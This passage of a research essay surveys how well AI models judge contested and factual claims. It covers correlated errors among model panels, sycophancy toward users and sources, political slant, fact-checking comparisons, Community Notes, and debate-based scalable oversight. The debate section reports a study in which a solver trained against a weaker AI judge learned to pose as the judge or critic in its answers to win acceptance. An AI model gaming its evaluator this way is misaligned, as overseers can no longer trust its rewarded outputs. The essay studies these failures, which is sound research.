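Much of this error may come from how models use the labels rather than from mistakes about the facts. On 400 claims the verdicts were only one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true", and models differ in how often they choose the middle labels. Gemini chose "true" or "false" for 83% of claims, while Sonar did so for 43%.

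The models were also very confident, rating their confidence 9 or 10 on 76% of answers. Their verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims when all five rated their confidence at least 9, but on 54% when at least one rated it 6 or less. A user who consults several models could therefore treat one unsure answer as a warning.

### Why agreement proves little

Agreement among models is weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics shows how weak. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

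σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent judges, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Correlated judges are therefore worth as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A hundred judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 100 / 50.5, or about two, independent judges. A million would also count as about two, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 count as more than five.

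*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

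Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Kohli estimates that human panels counted as four to six independent judges on the same material. Some of the models' shared "errors" may come from reading a sentence more carefully than most people did, but the correlation was just as high on another test with a fixed answer key.

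Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on similar questions and got the equivalent of only about two independent votes. They slightly improved the accuracy of small panels by replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes.

Models can share factual errors too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions with known answers. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

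The highest correlation comes from forecasting, where predictions can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is expected, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But that applies to people too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

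This problem may get worse as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Web search could add to the problem by sending several models to the same misleading page. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of claims about the conflict in the Middle East, warns that people are already planting content online to influence chatbots' answers.

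None of these studies measured how correlated the models' errors are on contested claims, where nobody can identify the errors. The correlation there could well be higher, because the models were trained on the same historians' work and the same papers. If five models all gave an 80% chance that the New Deal prolonged the Depression, it would be safer to treat their answers as one or two opinions than as five.

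### Bending to the user

A model's verdict can also depend on who is asking. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They added a sentence to each question endorsing an option the model had not chosen. The sentence either presented this option as the user's own belief or credited it to an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The endorsed option was right in half the cases.

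Claude Sonnet 5 switched to match a user's bare opinion 78% of the time and to match a trustworthy source 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 switched 21% of the time for the user and 27% for the source. A good judge would respond strongly to the source and hardly at all to the user's opinion. Opus 5 resisted the user's opinion but resisted the source almost as much, while Sonnet 5 gave far too much weight to both.

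The models responded similarly whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to whatever information they are given, and are not mainly trying to please the user. Training a model to resist users could therefore make it worse at changing its mind when someone finds a new document, which is a large part of judging a contested claim.

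Models also shift their answers on political questions toward the asker's stated politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. Because these questions have no answer key, the study compared the models' answers with those of each party's supporters. With no information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

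Someone who writes "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" might seem to be asking for a conservative view, so the experiment may overstate how much models tailor their answers to the asker in ordinary use. It still shows that a single questionnaire can't establish a model's politics. When asked what the anonymous asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, so they apparently assumed that person had liberal views.

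### Slant and hidden instructions

People notice a slant in models' ordinary answers too. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model had written them. On average, the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side. Grok's did not, although they leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

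These were questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal, and a model could have liberal opinions and still judge facts fairly. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) offers some support for this. It used GPT-4o to label partisan content in news broadcasts, then repeated part of the work using four other models with different reported leanings, including Grok. All of them matched human labels about equally well. But the human labelers may have been biased themselves, as the paper acknowledges.

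Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts. This doesn't prove that the chatbots are biased, because the Republican-leaning posts may have contained more errors. Earlier studies found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and by crowds. Swapping the party names in otherwise identical claims would help to distinguish bias from a real difference in accuracy.

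Developers can also influence verdicts through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 American policy dilemmas in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave five models system prompts that assigned a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character, and three other AI models scored the answers from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right). The assigned character changed a model's initial political position but did little to stop it from moving towards the user's opinion.

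In 2025 Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa when nobody had asked. Dawn reported that its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorised modification". Users noticed because the posts were out of place. If a change to the instructions had instead made Grok rate one side of a dispute 70% likely to be right rather than 60%, the change could have affected far more answers before anyone caught it.

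### Even-handed answers and refusals

AI companies have responded to such worries by adopting policies that call for balance. Anthropic wants Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", according to Fortune (2025). It tests this by comparing Claude's replies to pairs of prompts, one written from the left and one from the right (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a similar effort to keep ChatGPT objective by default, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The companies also face political pressure. Since July 2025, the White House has required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI.

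Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests are opaque, leave "bias" and "neutral" loosely defined, and don't ask people to rate the answers. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its results also depended partly on which AI did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them had not done what the user asked.

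Equal treatment makes sense for disputes about values, but for factual claims it can conflict with accuracy. If the evidence makes one explanation 90% likely, a reply that gives both explanations the same weight misleads the reader. A model that answered 50% to every question would be even-handed, but its answers wouldn't help anyone tell which claims are true. Paired prompts are still useful for detecting when a model requires more evidence from one side than the other.

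Some models go further and decline to give a verdict. The main argument for this is that one popular model answers millions of people, so its mistakes don't cancel out as those of many separate advisers might. A model that sets out both cases also keeps the trust of people who disagree. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people on both sides approved nearly equally of answers with a paragraph for each side, and their approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that took their own side.

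Abstaining leaves the user with no answer. Jordanov and colleagues gave this as one reason for not letting their models abstain, and added that a model can express doubt through its confidence rating. Refusals can also be biased if a model judges one party's claims but declines to judge the other's as too controversial.

Declining to judge a claim amounts to giving it a 50% probability. Over many claims, answering 50% earns a better Brier score than badly overconfident verdicts but a worse one than calibrated verdicts. A model with a good record on similar questions should usually give its probability and its reasons. The case for declining is stronger on claims unlike any that people have scored, because nobody knows whether the model is calibrated or overconfident on them.

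### AI against professional fact-checkers

Researchers can compare AI verdicts on some claims with human ones. Renault and colleagues did this for 100 posts, treating professional fact-checkers' ratings as the truth. Grok's replies on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with them more often, at rates not significantly different from the human rate, but a sample of 100 posts is too small to establish that these versions were as good as the fact-checkers.

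An AI that judged much better than the fact-checkers could score worse on such a test, as on any test that uses human opinion as the answer key. Archives of past fact-checks are also skewed, because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8.0% of 118,112 verdicts were "true". If a test asked only whether the fact-checkers had rated each claim true, a program that always answered "no" would get 92% right. By contrast, Grok, which checks whatever users send it, judged 51.4% of posts true when it gave a true-or-false answer.

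In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models predict which of six ratings the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. Ordinary models did poorly. Reasoning helped very little, web search helped moderately, and supplying selected evidence worked better. These models are older than the ones Lenz tested, and predicting the exact rating is partly a test of how well a model knows PolitiFact's distinctions between neighbouring ratings.

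AI models get some of their accuracy from the human fact-checkers they might replace. ASL19 found signs that Grok is more accurate when professional fact-checks of a claim exist. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, logged 39 major chatbot errors in five months and noticed that some chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. An AI that finds and repeats a good fact-check is useful, but this is little evidence of how it would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

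### Notes that opponents find helpful

The best evidence in AI's favour comes from Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers write short corrections or explanations for misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes too.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such program for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher on average than the human notes. The difference was about 10 points among centrists, on a scale from 0 to 100, and shrank towards both political extremes, faster on the right.

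People did better on a cruder measure, the share of notes that X displayed (18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI's). But the AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which the system penalises. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the human notes (0.21 compared with 0.18).

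This study measured whether the notes were helpful and did not check whether they were true. Most helpful notes probably are true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, from before AI programs could write them, which found 97% entirely accurate. But agreement between political opponents is a weaker guide to truth on contested claims, because a note that both sides like may avoid the point in dispute. The AI's advantage was also largest on subjects such as health and conspiracy theories, where Li and Bakker think authoritative sources make the facts easier to establish.

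AI now writes much of what Community Notes displays. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the company's own program wrote 52% of the notes raters judged helpful in June 2026, using only 22% of all ratings. The program uses past ratings to choose and improve its notes, so it is partly learning what raters like.

People still decide which notes appear, but fewer may be taking part. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study that compared activity in the three months after Grok arrived on X with the earlier trend. Volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes than expected.

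## Can a debate between AIs help a weaker judge find the truth?

An AI that judged contested claims better than people do would sometimes contradict them, and people would have to decide whether to believe it without being able to redo its work. Scalable oversight is meant for this situation, in which a weaker judge evaluates a stronger system. The judge can be a person or a less capable AI, and its verdicts can also serve as the reward for training the stronger system.

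One way to help a weaker judge is to split a hard question into easier ones that people can answer. Another is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before the judge. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it.

### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game between two AIs. Each AI sees a question and gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which AI gave the most true, useful information. That AI wins, the other loses, and training makes both better at winning.

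"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking two AIs where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would branch into hundreds of points, but the debate follows a single branch, and the person has to judge only the statement at the end of it. If Alice and Bob are both strong, each steers towards the points that hurt the other most, so the result on one branch is evidence about all of them. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game, without understanding the moves.

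Debate helps a weaker judge only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. The idea is that a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, and it may hold for some questions and not others. In a first experiment, two AIs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple program that had to identify it. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

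They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Suppose the judge is a program that can do only fairly quick calculations. On its own, it can solve the problems in a class called P. If an AI can give it a solution to check, such as a completed Sudoku, it can settle problems in the larger class NP. If two perfect players debate in front of the judge, for as many rounds as it has time to follow, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation took.

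Counting primes shows how this is possible. Alice says how many primes there are below a trillion, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They then split that half the same way. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

The theorem gives both players unlimited computing power, and under the original rules an honest AI might need an impossibly long calculation to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules that let the honest AI win with a manageable calculation, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But the rules require the AI to write out its whole argument in a form people could check, so the debate is no longer short.

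No set of debate rules can make up for missing evidence. Irving and colleagues note that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals how it landed.

### A flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose even when both sides know that the other's argument is wrong. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime, when it is actually 89 × 97. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that there are none from 2 to 30, from 31 to 60 or from 61 to 92. Bob challenges the last range, produces 89 and wins.

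The number could instead be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both AIs can run a quick test to confirm that it is not prime, so they know one of Alice's ranges must contain a factor. But no known method can find the factor in a reasonable time, so Bob has to guess which range to challenge. If Alice offers ten ranges in each round, he has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the range with the factor in the first round, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly in all of the first three. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. A long argument about the New Deal could have the same problem, with hundreds of plausible steps leading to a conclusion that other evidence rules out.

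*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge directly. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the paper's main theorem in July 2026.

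In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice might pick one and say that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 the nine times in ten she is right and loses 0.9 the one time she is wrong. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to keep her gains small, using not much more computing power than she does. The bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

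Bob can now unfairly attack a correct argument by doubting every step a little. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. For a chain of 60 steps that must all hold, ρ is 60, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 60% doubt about the conclusion. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can have a much lower ρ.

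The proof also assumes that Alice can answer each of the smaller claims correctly and that the person judges correctly at the bottom. If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. True claims may therefore fail, which is safer than letting false ones through.

### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In the earliest experiments with written debates, short exchanges did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In later experiments, debate helped when the AIs could quote a text hidden from the judge, but much less when the judge could read it too, according to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

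In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on subjects about which the judges already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with either one AI (consultancy) or two (debate), and then answered again. The judges could ask questions, and the AIs could cite sources. Every AI was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In consultancy, the AI argued for the right answer about half the time. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

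| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The lead was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the smaller lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The leads differ because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy and raised the sceptical judges' accuracy.

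When a lone AI consultant argued for a wrong answer to judges who had begun with the right one, about half of them switched. Among mainstream judges, about 60% did.

Debate also made the judges' confidence match their accuracy more closely, but their probabilities were still not very useful. Their Brier score was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

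Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with copies of GPT-4o, each told to act as a person with a certain age, politics and set of beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 70.1% for people. When the debaters didn't know, the AI judges were right 77.3% of the time. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, so the personas account for its whole advantage over people, though it isn't clear why they helped. To see whether the method worked on another subject, the researchers also tested AI judges, but not people, on claims about climate change.

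The answer key for the COVID-19 claims came from experts who had checked each claim against articles in scientific journals, so a right answer is one that agrees with published research. This standard is reasonable for claims about masks, but it excludes questions on which the research is divided, such as where the virus came from. If a debate had talked a sceptic out of a true belief that contradicted published research, the study would also have counted this as an improvement. The experiment is good evidence that debate can move people towards what specialists agree on, including people who distrust those specialists, but specialists do not agree on contested claims.

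### People and AIs as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. The judges then chose between two more specific statements, for example that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, or that it only supported early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each giving three speeches of at most 100 words.

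The table shows how often people and several AI models chose the right statement before and after a debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount after debate (p = 0.028), while after consultancy it stayed about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started at 41.3%, and guessing again at random would have raised that to 50%, so about half of its 16-point gain could have come from people abandoning their first answers without learning which was right. After a debate, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Combining several people's votes, weighted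 by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved and the small model Gemma got much worse, while the changes for the other three could be due to chance. The AI judges had probably read most of the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to teach them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind. An AI company that wanted to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones would therefore have to test each combination of judge and debaters.

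### Debate as a reward for stronger models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied what distinguishes the combinations that work. A strong AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy of it acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was right. Its verdicts could be used as training rewards, although this study didn't train any models. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

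The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 0 to 100 scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Judges accepted wrong solutions less often, and that is the mistake that matters most in training. In programming, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so the benefit did not come merely from hearing more argument. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further replies made no difference.

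In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the failed pairings, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one, because it then mostly summarised the two sides. Elasky and colleagues studied only five pairings, so they treat their explanation for the successes and failures as a hypothesis. They have not tested it on tasks without a clear answer.

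Google DeepMind later trained a model this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded an AI when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions to mathematics problems. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to please the judge instead of solving the problems. Late in training, nearly all its solutions contained comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. The judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were right.

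The judge remained reliable for much longer when a critic trained alongside the solver. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the real answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the gain of about two points because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training to avoid a collapse.

The critic also learned tricks. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and rarely admitted that a solution was right even when instructed to. A judge of mathematics can test a quibble by doing the calculation. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when no such check is available.

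### Questioning a single AI

A person could also question a single AI instead of judging a debate between two. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) borrow this approach from computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The person asks the AI for details and checks them, accepting the claim after enough checks pass and rejecting it if any check fails.

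Suppose an AI writes a history of the New Deal with 1,000 quotations and says that all are accurate. If at least 10% are wrong, a person who checks one at random has at least a 10% chance of finding an error. The chance that 29 random checks all pass is at most 0.9 to the power 29, or under 5%, however clever the AI is. But if the person wrongly rejects an accurate quotation 1% of the time, even a perfect set has only about a 75% chance of passing all 29 checks (0.99 to the power 29). More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, so the checks have to be easy enough for a tired person to get right.

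The guarantee requires a claim that is definitely true or false, and checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. Checking quotations and dates qualifies, but asking "why do you give this evidence so much weight?" does not, because nobody knows how often an AI with a wrong verdict would answer badly. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, an AI took the person's place and questioned another AI about difficult exam questions. Answers left unrevised after questioning were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

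### When no step is false

Debate is meant to expose lies, but informed people can disagree about a contested claim without anyone saying anything false. Suppose a dispute has 20 independent pieces of evidence, and the odds of the claim before seeing them are 1 to 15. Alice thinks each piece is 1.2 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Bob thinks the figure is 1.1. Alice's ratios multiply to 38 and Bob's to 6.7, so Alice thinks the claim is 72% likely and Bob thinks it is 31% likely. They could find where they differ by repeatedly halving the evidence, as with the primes, until one piece was left. The judge would then have to decide whether the right figure for that piece was 1.1 or 1.2, which hardly anyone could do.

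Halving works much better if most of the disagreement is about one number. In the Rootclaim debate, for example, the two sides disagreed mostly about how surprising an early cluster of cases at the market would be. The AIs can argue about facts that bear on such a number, and the judge may be able to check some of them.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing how people weigh shared evidence. In its experiment, AIs accused different suspects in four detective stories with known culprits. Both sides had the same facts and were told not to invent any. The 369 human judges read only the debate. When the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be more manipulative, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. Some of the rewritten arguments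 contained fallacies, which a careful judge could have caught. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments would probably have less effect.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story always used the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain part of this gap. The average of the two figures, 52%, is barely better than guessing between two suspects. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, so telling judges what to look for might help.

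Only one side used the manipulative style in each of these debates. Training might teach both AIs the same tricks, which may cancel out when the two sides have similar roles, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. But the long-winded critic in the DeepMind experiment shows that a trick can favour one role over the other.

A better answer, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that conclusions drawn from many pieces of evidence are often stable. Take the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, and suppose two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being badly flawed, the claim has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the flaws tend to occur together. Bob can't defeat this argument by doubting every study a little, and the judge doesn't need to get each study exactly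 right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that an argument that does depend on the exact weight of many uncertain judgements is suspect anyway and should fail.

How far this helps depends on how one-sided the evidence is. If a share s of the studies is favourable, then

ρ = s / (s − ½).

This gives 4 at 67%, but 11 at 55% and 51 at 51%. Debate should therefore work best on disputes where the evidence clearly favours one side but people have failed to see it, as many geologists did with continental drift. On closely balanced disputes, an honest prover may be unable to win on either side. That isn't necessarily a bad result, because the right verdict is often close to 50%.

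A stable argument can also address the wrong question. It may show that most studies favour a drug without showing that the drug works. Most studies of hormone therapy before the 2002 trial were favourable, and that would still have been true without several of them. But if healthier women were choosing the treatment, that could have biased all the studies at once. An opposing AI could win that debate with this single objection if it thought of it and the judge was willing to weigh one good objection against dozens of studies.

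## What can be checked when the answer is never revealed?

Debate still leaves the verdict to a judge who may be wrong. Several other methods score an AI's judgments using only its own answers, other judges' answers or the partial knowledge of specialists. Nobody has to know the correct answer, so researchers could try most of these methods today on contested questions about the New Deal or the origin of COVID-19.

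### Catching contradictions

Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that the New Deal ended the Depression and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it did not. The right probabilities must add up to 100%, but these add up to 110%, so the two errors total at least 10 percentage points. We can therefore tell, without any historical evidence, that at least one answer is off by 5 points or more.

An AI that assigns 100% to a claim and 0% to its negation is perfectly consistent but may still be completely wrong. A consistency check can prove that a judge's error is at least a certain size, but it can't rule out a larger error.

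Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, rates equivalent positions the same way. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Across 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but a 0% chance after Black played the move Leela recommended. Even a beginner can see that these two estimates conflict, although a grandmaster might not know the correct figure.

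Leela would still beat the grandmaster, so a judge can fail some consistency checks and yet be better than any person. Whether a judge passes depends partly on how hard the testers look for failures. When Fluri and colleagues deliberately searched for positions that Leela would evaluate inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many serious failures as when they sampled positions at random.

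The researchers also asked GPT-4 about events years in the future. On 10.9% of the questions, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Telling it to consider both versions before answering reduced this to 2.9%. Its answers still changed when the questions were reworded, so the instruction had improved its results on one check without making it more consistent in general.

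These experiments did not show whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured this using ten checks and questions whose answers were known. They treated a forecaster's probabilities as prices at which it has to accept bets. The AI in the New Deal example would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the New Deal ended the Depression, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it did not. Anyone who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1. The guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. (The actual measure uses a logarithmic payoff, which makes contradictions near 0% and 100% more costly.)

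The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across a range of models from 2024. A correlation of 1 would mean inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly. The last row shows how well errors on a general knowledge test predicted the Brier score.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
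| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| General knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check requires the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. It may be more informative than the check on opposites because it is harder to pass without thinking. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the check on opposites but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and consistency.

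When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, the model became more consistent on the checks they had used for the adjustment, but its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. This makes sense, because if a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, the obvious repair is to change these to 55% and 45%, but the right answers might be 10% and 90%.

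Many such checks can be run on contested claims. In the earlier example, an AI gives COVID-19 a 70% chance of an animal origin and expects an 18% chance that the Wuhan Institute of Virology's records would prove a leak. Its present estimate has to equal the average of its possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Proof of a leak would reduce the estimate to zero. A search that found no proof would be evidence against a leak, so it should raise the estimate to about 85%. An AI that said it would stay at 70% after such a search would be contradicting itself, because the average would then be only 57% (0.82 × 70%).

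Testers can also ask a model the same question many times and change only the presentation. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) analyses when agreement among the answers indicates that they are correct. It does if the presentation causes random, independent errors. But if the model has a bias that no change of presentation affects, it will give the same wrong answer every time.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

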